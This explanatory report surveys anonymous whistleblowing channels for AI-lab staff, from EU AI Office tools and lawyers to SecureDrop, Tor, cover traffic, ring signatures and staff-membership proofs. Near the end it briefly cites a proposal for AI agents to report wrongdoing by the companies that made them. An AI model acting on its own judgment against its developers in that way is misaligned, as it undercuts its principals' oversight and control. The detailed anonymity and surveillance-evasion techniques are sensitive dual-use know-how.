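EQS appears to supply the software here as well. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, lists the tool at an address on EQS's Integrity Line domain. The AI Office also runs a complaints tool for the general public, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports an EQS copyright notice on it. A reporter who distrusts the operator of OpenAI's hotline would therefore gain little on that point by going to the regulator, although the report would no longer go to their employer.

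Staff who choose the wrong tool could lose their anonymity. The public complaints tool also has a "Secure Inbox" but requires complainants to identify themselves. A third route, for companies that build products on another provider's model, also requires identification. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps files from this third route for ten years, and the accused company can obtain access to them to defend itself.

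There appear to be no official figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool. AI CERTS's *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, an article from a company that sells AI certifications, also found none as of early 2026. For rough comparison, it reports that the Commission received 20 reports in 2024 through the channel for its digital markets law and receives about 100 messages a year through its antitrust channel. If those numbers are right, even a successful AI channel might receive only a few dozen reports a year.

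### Reporting through a lawyer

A lawyer can pass on an employee's report without naming the employee. Unlike a hotline operator, the lawyer works for the employee, and attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing the lawyer to reveal what the employee said in confidence. The lawyer can also ask how many people knew a detail, such as a test date, before deciding whether to include it, and can reword the report so that it no longer sounds like the employee.

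The SEC has built this arrangement into its reward programme. Anyone can send the SEC a tip anonymously, but an anonymous tipster must have a lawyer to remain eligible for a reward. The lawyer verifies the client's identity, keeps a signed copy of the tip form and submits a version without the name. The SEC can ask for the signed copy if it suspects deliberate lies. The tipster has to reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays a reward.

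The SEC handles securities violations, so a skipped biological test is not automatically its concern, but it could become one if the company had told investors that it ran the full set of tests. AIWI notes that American insiders may qualify for SEC protection if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders, and that a report to the EU AI Office does not automatically forfeit that protection. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the programme's main anti-retaliation law protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who used only the company hotline would not have that protection.

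AIWI also cites SEC data in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. That high share is partly to be expected, since a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But the figure supports the advice to see a lawyer before using an internal channel. Legal advice costs money, however, and few employment lawyers know what a biological evaluation is. AIWI connects insiders, anonymously if they wish, with lawyers who work for free, and supplies technical experts to help.

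### Proposals for an independent hotline

Company hotlines and regulators are not natural places to take a vague worry. In a 2024 essay in *MIT Technology Review*, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline that lab staff could contact for an informal expert opinion before they had enough for a formal complaint. Some staff would probably use it, given the self-doubt reported in AIWI's earlier survey. The independent body in Saunders's example would go further and receive formal reports.

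The recent firings at OpenAI have strengthened the case for a channel outside the companies. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing.

The most practical objection is that calling such a hotline could put the caller in a worse legal position than using the company's own. SB 53 does not protect reports to a private nonprofit. An engineer who described test results to a volunteer expert could be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Describing the problem only in general terms would avoid this, but the expert would often know too little to judge it. Unless lawyers ran the hotline, a court could probably also order its staff to hand over their notes.

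A hotline that collected details would become a target for competitors and foreign intelligence services, because its files might describe unreleased models or how far a model can help with a biological weapon. The hotline could reduce this risk by refusing documents and deleting notes after each call, but then its staff could not tell when several callers had described the same problem.

A private hotline also cannot compel a company to produce its test logs. If its expert wrongly reassures the engineer, a real danger may go unreported. If the expert agrees that the worry is serious, the engineer still has to report it to someone with the power to investigate. AIWI argues that people can already raise concerns anonymously with the EU AI Office, whose experts can both evaluate the concerns and intervene. That weakens the case for a separate body in Europe, provided the office has enough experts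 to answer. American staff have no domestic equivalent, and funding one would be awkward. If the developers funded it, the operator would again be paid by the companies, and if their critics did, the developers would have a reason to dismiss its findings.

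## Encrypted drop systems

An encrypted drop system is software that accepts messages and documents while hiding their content and the sender's network address. A hotline operator, by contrast, receives the engineer's network address and can read the report, so the engineer has to trust the operator with both. News organisations were the first to use encrypted drop systems widely, to hear from sources inside governments.

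Encrypting a message protects only part of what a source needs to hide. If the engineer emails a regulator using PGP, a long-established way to encrypt email, nobody else can read the text, but the email provider still has a record of when the two were in contact. Tow Center's *Legal Protections of SecureDrop* points out that this record may be enough to endanger a source, and that officials can seize it from the provider. According to the documentation of SecureDrop, a widely used drop system, American authorities have secretly obtained such records from phone and email companies in many leak prosecutions.

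### How Tor hides an address

Tor is a free network that passes internet traffic through a chain of volunteer-run servers called relays. The engineer's browser normally picks three relays and wraps each request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the request next. The engineer's address is visible only to the first relay, and the destination only to the last.

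Many drop systems run as onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor, at addresses ending in ".onion". The engineer and the site each build a chain of relays, and the two chains meet, so neither side learns the other's network address. Because the site never receives the engineer's address, the engineer doesn't have to rely on a promise to discard it, as they would with a hotline.

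Someone who watches both ends of the connection may still be able to identify the user by matching the timing of the traffic. Few employers could do this for a connection to a newspaper, but a company that ran its own drop would control both ends if the engineer used it from the office. The Tor Project, which maintains the software, also warns of malicious relays that try to identify users.

### A submission through SecureDrop

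The programmer Aaron Swartz wrote the first version of SecureDrop in 2012. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit, has maintained it since 2013. Suppose the engineer wants to send the test log to a newspaper that uses SecureDrop.

The engineer opens Tor Browser and enters the newspaper's .onion address. The site generates a codename, which works as the engineer's passphrase. SecureDrop's *How To Submit* advises sources to memorise it and destroy any written copy. The engineer types a message, attaches the log and submits both. Each upload can be up to 500 MB.

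The server then encrypts the submission with the newspaper's public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In the classic setup, the private key is on a laptop that never connects to the internet. A journalist downloads the encrypted file on another computer, carries it to the laptop on a USB stick and opens it there. Any malware in the file can't send anything out, and hackers who break into the newspaper's network won't find the key. SecureDrop has since combined the two computers into one laptop that opens files in an isolated environment without internet access.

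The journalist can also strip the log's metadata before showing it to anyone else. This protects the engineer from readers of the published story, but not from the journalist, who already has the metadata. If the engineer had sent the log to their own company instead, stripping the metadata after receipt would be too late.

The engineer logs in again with the codename to read the reply. SecureDrop's *After You Submit* advises deleting each reply after reading it. An engineer who forgets the codename has to start a new conversation. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, anyone who finds the codename can read any replies that haven't been deleted and write to the journalist as the engineer.

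The SecureDrop server keeps the date and time of only the newest message from each source. Someone who seized the server while it was switched off would find encrypted messages and scrambled codenames. Submissions arrive in readable form and can stay in a running server's memory for up to 24 hours, so an attacker who controlled the server could read each new report. The security firm 7ASecurity tested SecureDrop and rated its lack of full disk encryption a medium-severity weakness.

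SecureDrop requires organisations to keep the servers on their own premises so that nobody can obtain the data by secretly approaching a hosting company. It also relies on the organisation wanting to protect its sources and resisting demands to identify them. A newspaper has good reason to do so. An AI company that ran SecureDrop for its own staff could read every report on the server, and would have the least reason to protect a source when the report embarrassed its managers.

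These precautions make SecureDrop slow. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile et al., 2022) describes workshops with British news organisations, where participants put the delay at about a day because staff move messages by hand. Some sources had become anxious while waiting and dropped out. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler et al., 2025) reports that most reporters at The Guardian can't use SecureDrop directly and rely on a small technical team to pass messages on. With a launch a week away, the engineer might manage only a few exchanges.

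### The new SecureDrop protocol

*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement design with end-to-end encryption. The engineer's browser would encrypt the report before sending it, so the server would never hold readable text. An organisation could then rent a cloud server, because a cloud company that received a court order would have no readable reports to hand over.

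The design also reduces what the server can learn from traffic. Users can fetch their messages without revealing who they are, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation says the protocol needs no accounts and prevents the server from tracking the flow of messages. Sources store nothing on their devices between visits. The messages are also deniable, which means the cryptography doesn't give recipients a way to prove to others who wrote them.

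One remaining weakness is that the visitor's browser runs code supplied by the website, so a hacked server could send altered code that copies the report before encrypting it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025) is developing WEBCAT, a tool to let browsers verify the code. Berra and colleagues wrote in July that work to integrate the protocol would begin in 2026, so newsrooms may use the older design for some time.

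### GlobaLeaks

GlobaLeaks is free software for setting up a reporting portal. It resembles a commercial hotline's web form more than SecureDrop does, and report handlers don't need a special offline computer. According to the project, more than 30,000 organisations use it, including companies, public agencies and news outlets. Each operator decides whether people can reach the portal through Tor, the ordinary web or both. Only the Tor route hides the engineer's network address from the operator.

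Regulators already use GlobaLeaks. The project lists Germany's Federal Office of Justice, Greece's National Transparency Authority and more than 300 Spanish public institutions as users. Italy's anti-corruption authority runs a customised version as an onion service. According to the Tor Project's *Italian Anti-Corruption Authority (ANAC) Adopts Onion Services*, most people who report corruption start anonymously and give their names only once they know that someone is addressing their concerns.

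Blueprint for Free Speech's *Expanding Anonymous Tipping in Europe* found that secure online drops produce more reports overall and that public authorities consider them valuable. People trust a drop more when its operator promotes it and has a record of responding. An AI regulator could install the software quickly but would still need staff to answer the reports.

### How contact alone can expose a source

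Tor hides which site someone visits, but not that they are using Tor. SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* warns that anyone who monitors the network can detect Tor use, even long afterwards if they keep logs. It tells sources not to use their employer's network or hardware.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues imagine a leaked document that could have come from any of 67 civil servants. Investigators with access to network records could look for the one who had used Tor. In Session's *Interview with CoverDrop author Dan*, one of the co-authors adds that the only Tor user at a company may be in trouble even if nobody works out whom they contacted.

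The engineer is in a worse position than the civil servant, because the report's content already narrows the suspects to six people. If the company's logs show that only one of them used Tor that week, the manager will probably suspect that person. This would be weak evidence, since some technical staff use Tor for their work, but a manager with a grudge could act on it anyway.

An employer normally can't see what staff do on personal devices and outside networks, so Tor is good enough for most reports if they avoid company equipment. The risk is greater if a government gets involved, for example if police investigating a suspected model theft obtain records from internet providers.

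### Cover traffic

Cover traffic is a stream of dummy messages that hides when someone sends a real one. Researchers at the University of Cambridge designed CoverDrop, which uses a news app to produce this traffic. The Guardian deployed the system in its app in April 2025 as Secure Messaging. The app regularly sends decoy messages, according to the university's announcement.

Every copy of the app sends encrypted dummy messages. When a source writes to a journalist, the app replaces the next dummy with the real message, which is the same size. The app encrypts a real message twice, first for the journalist and then for a server at The Guardian. The server removes the outer layer from each message, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It then adds new dummies to fill a fixed-size batch. Each journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt everything in it, but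 can read only the messages addressed to that journalist. Replies travel back in much the same way.

Hugenroth and colleagues estimated how this would work for an imaginary news app with 30 million installations and up to 5 million daily users.

| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Text in one message | 512 bytes after compression, typically more than 800 characters |
| Encrypted message | About 800 bytes |
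| Delay before the phone sends it | Random, typically averaging 10 minutes |
| Traffic reaching the server | 85,000 to 850,000 messages an hour, of which 50 to 100 are real |
| Average delay at the server | 17 to 30 minutes |
| Batch for journalists | 500 messages, of which 10% to 12% are real |

A message could therefore arrive within an hour, much faster than through SecureDrop, although the journalist still has to read it. Other readers would each download up to 500 KB of extra data a day, about as much as one news story with pictures.

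The original 2022 design sent a message every hour, but phones restrict what apps can do in the background. The Guardian's version sends two messages after each time the reader closes the app, so people who never open it provide no cover traffic. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues had already noted that the anonymity set is the app's daily users, who may be a hundredth of the number who have installed it.

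Every installation of the app also stores an encrypted file of fixed size, so someone who seizes a phone can't tell whether its owner has ever written to a journalist. This protection can fail if they copy the file on two occasions and compare the copies. A three-word passphrase opens the file, and on phones with a suitable security chip, trying every combination would take about 14,000 years.

CoverDrop has no file uploads, partly to limit abuse. Spammers could still flood the server with messages, so Hugenroth and colleagues suggest limiting how many each network address can send. They also recommend blocking connections through Tor, because spammers could use it to get around the limit. Sources therefore have to trust The Guardian, whose server can tell real messages from dummies and could be used to identify senders.

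### Could a company use dummy messages?

A company could install a similar program on every work laptop, and it would add very little traffic. If 5,000 laptops each sent one 800-byte message every ten minutes, the server would receive 30,000 messages an hour, and each laptop would send about 115 KB a day. The security team would see the same pattern from the engineer's laptop as from everyone else's.

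However, the company controls the laptops, and its monitoring software could capture the report before the program encrypts it. CoverDrop likewise offers little protection on a phone that spyware has fully compromised.

The company must not run the server either, because whoever runs it can separate real messages from dummies. An outside body could run it, or several bodies could each run one server in a chain. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues propose such a chain for news organisations, so that an attacker would have to compromise every server on a message's route to trace the sender.

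The program would also need to be compulsory. If staff had to install it themselves, the few who did would stand out in the same way as Tor users. Even if everyone ran it, a message that arrived at 3 a.m. could only have come from a laptop that was on during the previous few hours. Over a long conversation, an observer could compare which laptops were on before each message and rule people out. Longer random delays would make this harder, but would also slow replies.

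Even a perfect version would leave the engineer among the six people who knew about the test, and would only stop network logs from narrowing the six down to one. That protection is still worth having, but a company willing to pay for it could start with something simpler, such as letting staff reach its existing hotline through Tor from their own devices.

### Drop systems open to AI staff

The clearest example of a drop system for AI staff is AIWI's *Third Opinion*, a service that helps insiders find out whether a concern is serious. AIWI runs its own copy of GlobaLeaks in Germany, which users can reach only through Tor. Users get a code to log back in but no notifications, because AIWI doesn't store email addresses. AIWI deletes a conversation after 21 days of inactivity, so someone who doesn't log in for a month could lose the answers.

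Third Opinion handles questions but doesn't investigate reports. AIWI tells users to leave out confidential information and anything that could identify them or their company. The engineer could ask how worrying it would be for a developer to test only an earlier version of a model. AIWI would help refine the question and find independent experts to answer it. In AIWI's example, this takes three weeks, and the engineer's company would have launched the model by then.

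AIWI also offers to discuss the question with users over anonymous calling software. It tells them to keep their cameras off and not to give their real names. But AI safety is a small field, so someone on the call could recognise a user's voice.

AIWI's security claims vary across its website. The Third Opinion page says that "100% security is never possible" and that many of the risks are on the user's side. The contact details on its staff survey page say that Tor makes a submission "virtually untraceable". Its home page calls Third Opinion end-to-end encrypted, but the Third Opinion page mentions only encrypted disks and an encrypted database. Those measures alone would not stop a running server from reading a question as it arrived.

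The EU AI Office uses a hosted secure inbox, and the nonprofit Psst can hold reports until a second person comes forward. AI staff can also use a newspaper's SecureDrop or The Guardian's Secure Messaging, but SB 53 does not protect reports to the press. Hugenroth and colleagues found that sources seldom stay completely anonymous to the journalist, who may need to confirm that they work at the company.

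### Trade secrets and model weights

An AI company can legitimately worry that a thief could use an outside drop to steal its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, if the drop accepts large encrypted files from anonymous senders. The weights are the company's most valuable files, and anyone who obtained them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

Size limits largely prevent thieves from using drop systems to steal model weights. If a model's weights filled a terabyte, a thief would need 2,000 uploads to send them through SecureDrop, which limits each upload to 500 MB. The hypothetical laptop program carries only 512 bytes of text per message, so one laptop would need more than 30,000 years to send them.

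Trade secrets are harder to protect because a valuable training method might fit in a paragraph. An employee could fill a text-only drop with unrelated secrets just as easily as the reporting form in Saunders's example. Encryption also prevents the company's security team from checking what was sent. The company could agree on confidentiality rules with the outside recipient, including a duty to delete irrelevant secrets, but it would have to trust the recipient to follow them.

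A drop whose recipients all work for the company avoids most of this risk, and could reasonably accept test logs and other files. For an outside drop, a sensible compromise is to accept only short messages at first. The engineer could name the missing test and the log that would prove it, and a regulator with the necessary powers could demand the log from the company. However, someone at the company might alter or delete the log first.

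## Verifiable anonymity and proof that the sender is on staff

The phrase "verifiably anonymous" in the Right to Warn letter could cover two checks. The sender could check that the channel keeps no record of who they are, and the recipient could check that the unnamed sender works at the lab. A channel can allow one check without the other, and an ordinary company hotline allows neither.

### What the reporter can check

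An engineer can most easily check what information the channel requires. If a form works over Tor and needs no login or email address, the operator never receives the engineer's name or network address.

Open source code lets outside experts look for hidden logging. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks both publish their code, but that alone doesn't show that the program people run was built from it. Experts can check this for software that the engineer installs if its build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. They compile the code themselves and compare the result with the file the operator hands out.

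A server is harder to check, because an auditor who inspects it can't guarantee that the operator won't change the program later. Remote attestation is a partial solution. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes it as part of a 2025 project between a Harvard lab and Psst. Some processors have a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor sends the engineer's device a signed statement identifying the program running in that area, and the device sends the report only if the program matches the published code.

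The engineer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the operator. Trapp notes that some makers have a history of security flaws, and suggests combining chips from several makers. The sealed area protects only the data inside it, so another machine that passes traffic to the server could still log the engineer's network address.

### Why some trust always remains

In *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (2022), Agrikola, Couteau and Maier asked whether a whistleblower could send a message anonymously without trusting anybody. In their scenario, the whistleblower joins a public conversation where everyone can see who posts what and the other participants are chatting innocently. The whistleblower would need to choose their posts so that anyone could extract a secret message from the whole conversation, but nobody could tell who put it there.

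A very small version of the problem has two participants who each post a 0 or a 1. The whistleblower posts the true answer to "Did the company skip the test?", and the other person's post is effectively random. If the posts match, the reader accepts that answer, and if they differ, the reader guesses. The reader is right three-quarters of the time. But the company already knows the true answer, so whenever the posts differ, it knows who the whistleblower is. Overall, it identifies the whistleblower three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time by guessing alone.

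Agrikola and colleagues proved that no protocol with a feasible number of rounds can make both delivery and anonymity nearly certain, even for a one-bit message. Their proof describes an attack in which the company replaces one participant's last post with random noise and tries to extract the message, then does the same with the other participant's last post. Replacing an innocent participant's post has no effect, but replacing the whistleblower's makes the message slightly harder to recover. The company then repeats this with earlier rounds. A conversation with no rounds left can't carry a message, so at least one of the whistleblower's posts must make a detectable difference.

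One known scheme gives weak anonymity, but only against a company whose computing effort is well below *c*², where *c* is the number of rounds in the conversation. It also assumes an idealised way of scrambling a program so that people can run it but learn nothing about how it works. *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing* (Quach, Tyner and Wichs, 2023) proves that little more is possible. It rules out any meaningful anonymity against attackers without such a fixed limit. Even against an attacker with roughly the same computing power as the participants, anonymity can be only weak.

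Agrikola and colleagues call their study purely theoretical, but it implies that the engineer needs somebody in the middle who will not collude with the company, such as the volunteers who run Tor's relays. They list more than a dozen earlier anonymous messaging systems, all of which rely on servers that don't collude. A designer can't remove the need for this trust, but can spread it over several independent parties so that no single one can identify the engineer.

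### Checking staff without cryptography

Proof that the sender is on staff matters most when the recipient is an outsider. A company investigator can often tell from a report's details that an insider wrote it, but a regulator or journalist may have no way to check a detail such as a version number. Without other proof, the engineer has to persuade them with details only an insider would know, and these shrink the anonymity set. Proof of employment would let the engineer leave some of those details out.

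To keep impostors out of its staff survey, AIWI recruits respondents through routes that give a first indication of who they are, asks insider questions, checks completion data, and afterwards removes answers that contradict each other.

Insider questions are a reasonable check for a survey, because a few impostors barely change a percentage. A regulator with a single report could be misled by one impostor. Insider questions also work less well for a permanent channel. If every employee knows the answer, it will eventually leak, and if only a few do, answering narrows down who the sender is.

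In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse certain military uses of AI. The organisers used human checkers, and Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that they verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous, and reported that all came from verified current employees.

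A couple of hundred staff were willing to let somebody check their employment as long as the public didn't see their names. But anyone who checks a badge or a work email address learns the person's name. The signature is then confidential rather than anonymous, and a court order or a stolen spreadsheet could expose every signer at once. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy task force linked to the Ethereum cryptocurrency, describes the same weakness in lists of workers who want to organise, where whoever checks identities comes under pressure to disclose names.

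### Ring signatures

A staff proof shows cryptographically that a sender belongs to a group without revealing which member they are. Most build on digital signatures. The signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An ordinary signature would prove that the sender works at the lab, but only by identifying them.

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the ring signature, which proves that someone on a list signed a message without revealing who. Its example is a cabinet minister who wants to leak a story about the prime minister and convince a journalist that it comes from the cabinet.

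Suppose the engineer's department has 40 people, each with a key pair of a common type called RSA. An RSA public key defines a function that anyone can compute forwards but only the holder of the private key can compute backwards. The engineer is number 17 on the list, and their software signs the report as follows:

1. It collects all 40 public keys. The other 39 people don't have to agree, and may never find out.
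2. It computes a hash of the report, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a word. The hash becomes the key *k* for an encryption function *E*ₖ.
3. It picks a random starting value *v* and a random number *x* for each of the 39 colleagues. It runs each colleague's *x* through that colleague's public function to get a value *y*.
4. It works out the one value of *y*₁₇ that completes the ring. Going around the ring means combining *v* with *y*₁ and encrypting the result, combining that with *y*₂ and encrypting again, and so on. After all 40 steps, the result must be *v* again:

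   *E*ₖ(*y*₄₀ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₃₉ ⊕ … *E*ₖ(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*) …)) = *v*

The symbol ⊕ is a simple way of combining two strings of bits. The software finds *y*₁₇ by working forwards from *v* through the first 16 people and backwards from *v* through the last 23. It then uses the engineer's private key to run function 17 backwards, which turns *y*₁₇ into *x*₁₇.

The finished signature contains the 40 public keys, *v* and the 40 values of *x*. To verify it, the recipient runs each *x* through the matching public function, hashes the report, goes around the ring and checks that the result is *v*.

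An outsider could pick random numbers for all 40 people, but the ring would almost certainly fail to close. To close it, they would have to run one person's function backwards, which takes that person's private key. The recipient can't identify the signer, because the value the engineer calculated looks as random as the other 39. Rivest and colleagues proved that every member of the ring was equally likely to have produced any given signature, so even a recipient with unlimited computing power has only a one-in-40 chance of naming the engineer from the signature alone.

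The anonymity guarantee holds even if the company keeps copies of its employees' private keys, because it already covers an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could work out those keys. The company could, however, use the copies to sign fake reports. Innocent colleagues can't prove that they didn't sign a report, so a manager would gain nothing by demanding proof.

Ring signatures also take little computation. Each extra person in the ring adds only one or two multiplications to signing or checking a message, and Rivest and colleagues considered rings of hundreds of people practical.

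The recipient can show the signature to others, which helps a journalist but may worry an engineer who wants only a regulator to know. The engineer can add the regulator's public key to the ring as a 41st member. The regulator knows that it didn't sign the report, so a member of staff must have. But if the report leaks, the signature won't prove to anyone else that a member of staff signed it, because the regulator could have done so.

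The main practical difficulty is finding the keys. Many software engineers have public keys on GitHub, the code-sharing site, but a biologist on the same team may not have one and so couldn't be in the ring. *mckiev's Shortform*, a forum post, proposes that a machine-learning company publish a list of its employees' keys so that any of them could report unsafe practices while being "100% sure" that nobody could identify them. That is too optimistic, because the cryptography hides only which key signed the report. The sender still has to hide the connection by using something like Tor.

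A basic ring signature also doesn't stop one person from posing as several. The engineer could sign five reports, and the recipients couldn't tell that they came from the same person. A linkable ring signature fixes this by adding a tag calculated from the signer's private key. Two reports by the same person then carry the same tag. But this weakens the protection against a company that has copies of the keys, because the company could calculate each employee's tag and look for a match.

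### Group signatures and one-time tokens

Group signatures are older than ring signatures. A manager sets up the group in advance and gives each member a special key. Only the manager can tell which member made a signature. A group signature can be shorter than a ring signature because it doesn't have to list all the members. Rivest and colleagues objected that the prime minister might control the manager. If an AI company were the manager, its staff would have to trust its promise not to identify them.

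A blind signature avoids this problem by letting somebody sign a token without seeing it. Suppose an outside organisation issues the tokens. In a toy version, its public key is (33, 3) and its private key is 7. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

- The engineer picks the token 5 and a secret number, 2. They multiply 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and send the 7 to the issuer along with their name.
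- The issuer checks that the engineer is on staff and hasn't had a token yet. It signs by raising 7 to the power of 7, which leaves 28.
- The engineer divides 28 by the secret number to get 14, which is a valid signature on the token 5.
- When the engineer later sends a report with the numbers 5 and 14, the recipient checks that 14³ leaves 5.

The issuer knows the engineer's name but has seen only the numbers 7 and 28. It can't connect them to 5 and 14, because it doesn't know the secret number. Real tokens work the same way, with numbers hundreds of digits long.

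The recipient keeps a list of used tokens and accepts each one only once, so nobody can send more reports than they have tokens. Employees could still give their tokens to someone else. The issuer should also send tokens to all staff on the same day every year, because if the engineer were the only person to request one that month, the request would identify them.

The technology is mature. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* describes Privacy Pass, a system of this general kind that Cloudflare and Apple use widely. There is not yet an organisation that staff trust to issue the tokens and that has an accurate list of who works at each company.

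### Proof from a company login or email

Some newer tools need no special keys because they use proof of employment that staff already have. Many rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

StealthNote is a public message board that works this way. According to Lisa A.'s *StealthNote* (2025), the app adds a hash of the user's message to a Google login request. The user signs in with a work account, and Google returns a signed token containing their name, email address, company domain and the hash. The browser then produces a proof that Google signed a token with this domain and hash. The server and other users can check the proof against Google's public key, but the name and email address never leave the user's device. mempirate (2025) describes a variation in which the token contains a one-off key that the user can then use to sign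 messages.

*Nozee* describes a similar tool and contrasts it with Blind, a workplace forum whose users must give the server their work email address.

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the login. Google learns that the engineer signed in to StealthNote, and a company that uses Google's business accounts can generally see which outside apps its staff have signed in to. In the version Lisa A. describes, the hash is also public. If Google kept the tokens it signed, it could match the hash to an account, unless the app mixed in a secret random number before hashing. These risks make the tool a particularly poor choice for staff at Google DeepMind, whose employer is part of the company that runs the login.

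Trapp's team built three prototypes that try to hide the check from the employer.

**A signed email.** Company mail servers add a cryptographic signature to outgoing email to help recipients filter out spam. The tool generates a random shopping list, and the engineer sends it from their work address to their personal one. They then upload the email to the tool, which checks the mail server's signature and issues a credential. The company sees only an employee emailing themselves a shopping list. But the email contains the engineer's address, so they have to trust whoever runs the tool to delete it. A security team that knows about the tool could also search old email for shopping lists.

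LinkedIn and GitHub have already verified many people's work email addresses. A browser extension can use a record of the sender's visit to one of these sites to prove that the site has confirmed the sender's address at the company, without revealing the address. The employer isn't involved. The proof also works for people who verified their address before leaving the company, so the recipient can't assume that the sender still works there.

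Large companies have recognisable blocks of network addresses, so Psst can check whether a request comes from a company's network. The engineer connects from the office to what looks like an ordinary website, and a shared delivery network secretly forwards the request to Psst. Psst sees the company's network address and issues a token as evidence that an anonymous person was recently on the company's network. Visitors to the office could also pass this test, though Trapp reports that Psst considers impostors a low risk at large technology companies. A bigger problem is that the engineer must use the employer's network, and monitoring software on a work laptop would detect the connection to Psst.

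The IETF (2026), an internet standards body, has published a draft for a new way to verify email addresses. The mail provider would confirm the address to the engineer's browser without learning which website asked. The website would still see the address, so the engineer would also need a zero-knowledge proof to stay anonymous.

### What a hostile employer could do

| Method | Who issues the keys or credentials | What stops one person from posing as many | How a hostile employer could interfere |
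|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Nobody; the signer uses keys that people already have | Nothing, unless the scheme adds a linking tag | Put fake keys in the staff directory, or show each person a different version |
| Group signature | The group manager | Only the manager can tell | Identify any signer, if the employer is the manager |
| Blind token | The issuer | Each person gets one token, which works once | If it is the issuer, sign each person's token with a different key |
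| Zero-knowledge proof of a Google login | Google | Nothing in StealthNote's basic design | Check which staff signed in to the app |
| Signed email | The employer's mail server, then the tool | The tool can limit each address to one credential | Search old email for the test message |

The most dangerous attacks use keys that look normal. The company could show the engineer a directory in which one colleague's key differs from the one everyone else sees. The ring signature includes the whole list of keys, so the altered key would identify the engineer. The company could also fill the directory with keys for people who don't exist. If 34 of the 40 keys were fake, the engineer would be one of only six possible senders.

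Staff can defend themselves if an outside organisation publishes a single list for everyone and the engineer's software checks its copy against that list before signing. Blind tokens are similarly safe from the different-keys attack if the issuer publishes one public key and the engineer's software checks the token against it before using it. Neither check would detect fake employees on the list, so someone would also have to audit it.

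A zero-knowledge proof can stop one person from posing as several by including a code calculated from the person's secret value and the topic of the report. The code is the same every time that person reports on that topic, but doesn't reveal who they are. Semaphore, an open-source tool that Ethereum IPTF lists among the existing options, uses this approach.

None of this stops an employer from creating extra staff accounts and sending fake reports through them. The employer could flood a regulator with false alarms, or have five apparent employees contradict the engineer. A recipient therefore shouldn't judge a claim by how many staff proofs support it.

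### Should anyone be able to unmask a malicious sender?

With a basic ring signature, an anonymous employee could knowingly make a false accusation against a colleague, and nobody could hold the accuser responsible. Yu, Jie and Li (2025) argue in *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* that this makes ordinary ring signatures hard to use in regulated settings. They also worry that malicious reports would damage trust in the whole system.

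Their alternative is a traceable ring signature for a government complaints website. A supervision centre helps issue each user's key and picks the other members of the ring at random. The signature includes the signer's encrypted public key, and the centre's supervisors each hold a share of the decryption key. A minimum number of them, perhaps five out of nine, must agree before they can reveal the signer.

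The signer's public key *P* is encrypted as two values, *C*₁ = *rG* and *C*₂ = *P* + *rY*, where *G* is a fixed public point on a mathematical curve and *r* is a random number. The centre's public key is *Y* = *sG*, where *s* is a secret number. The supervisors use their shares of *s* to compute *sC*₁, which equals *rY*, without any of them learning *s*. They then subtract *rY* from *C*₂ to recover *P*.

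Requiring several supervisors to agree protects the engineer from a single corrupt supervisor, but the scheme has a serious flaw as a channel for whistleblowers, because the centre must identify each reporter, honest or not, before it can read the report.

The scheme also lets people who didn't sign prove that they didn't. That protects innocent employees, but if a manager asked all 40 people in the ring for such a proof, the engineer would be the only one unable to give it. The published formulas don't appear to require signers to encrypt their own key. A malicious sender could encrypt a colleague's key instead, and the colleague would have to clear their name.

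*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, mainly for AI agents that report wrongdoing by the companies that made them. The system replaces the reporter's identity with a pseudonym and stores the link between the two in a protected vault. Only designated investigators may open the vault, and the system logs every access. Recipients can read a report without learning who sent it, a clear improvement on the traceable ring.

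For a human reporter, however, a vault provides confidentiality rather than anonymity, because it keeps a record of the name. Whoever reads the log can see that someone looked up the engineer's name, but only afterwards. If the company runs the vault, its managers may also decide who counts as a designated investigator. *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, based on the EU Whistleblower Directive, that reduces this risk by separating enrolment from reporting and spreading trust over several organisations. The system still allows someone to reveal an identity under controlled conditions.

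Some designs limit abuse without giving anyone the power to unmask a reporter at will. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier traceable ring signature scheme, by Fujisaki and colleagues, that automatically exposes anyone who signs two different messages under the same topic label. This deters spam, but it would also expose an engineer who corrected an earlier report, and it does nothing about a single false report.

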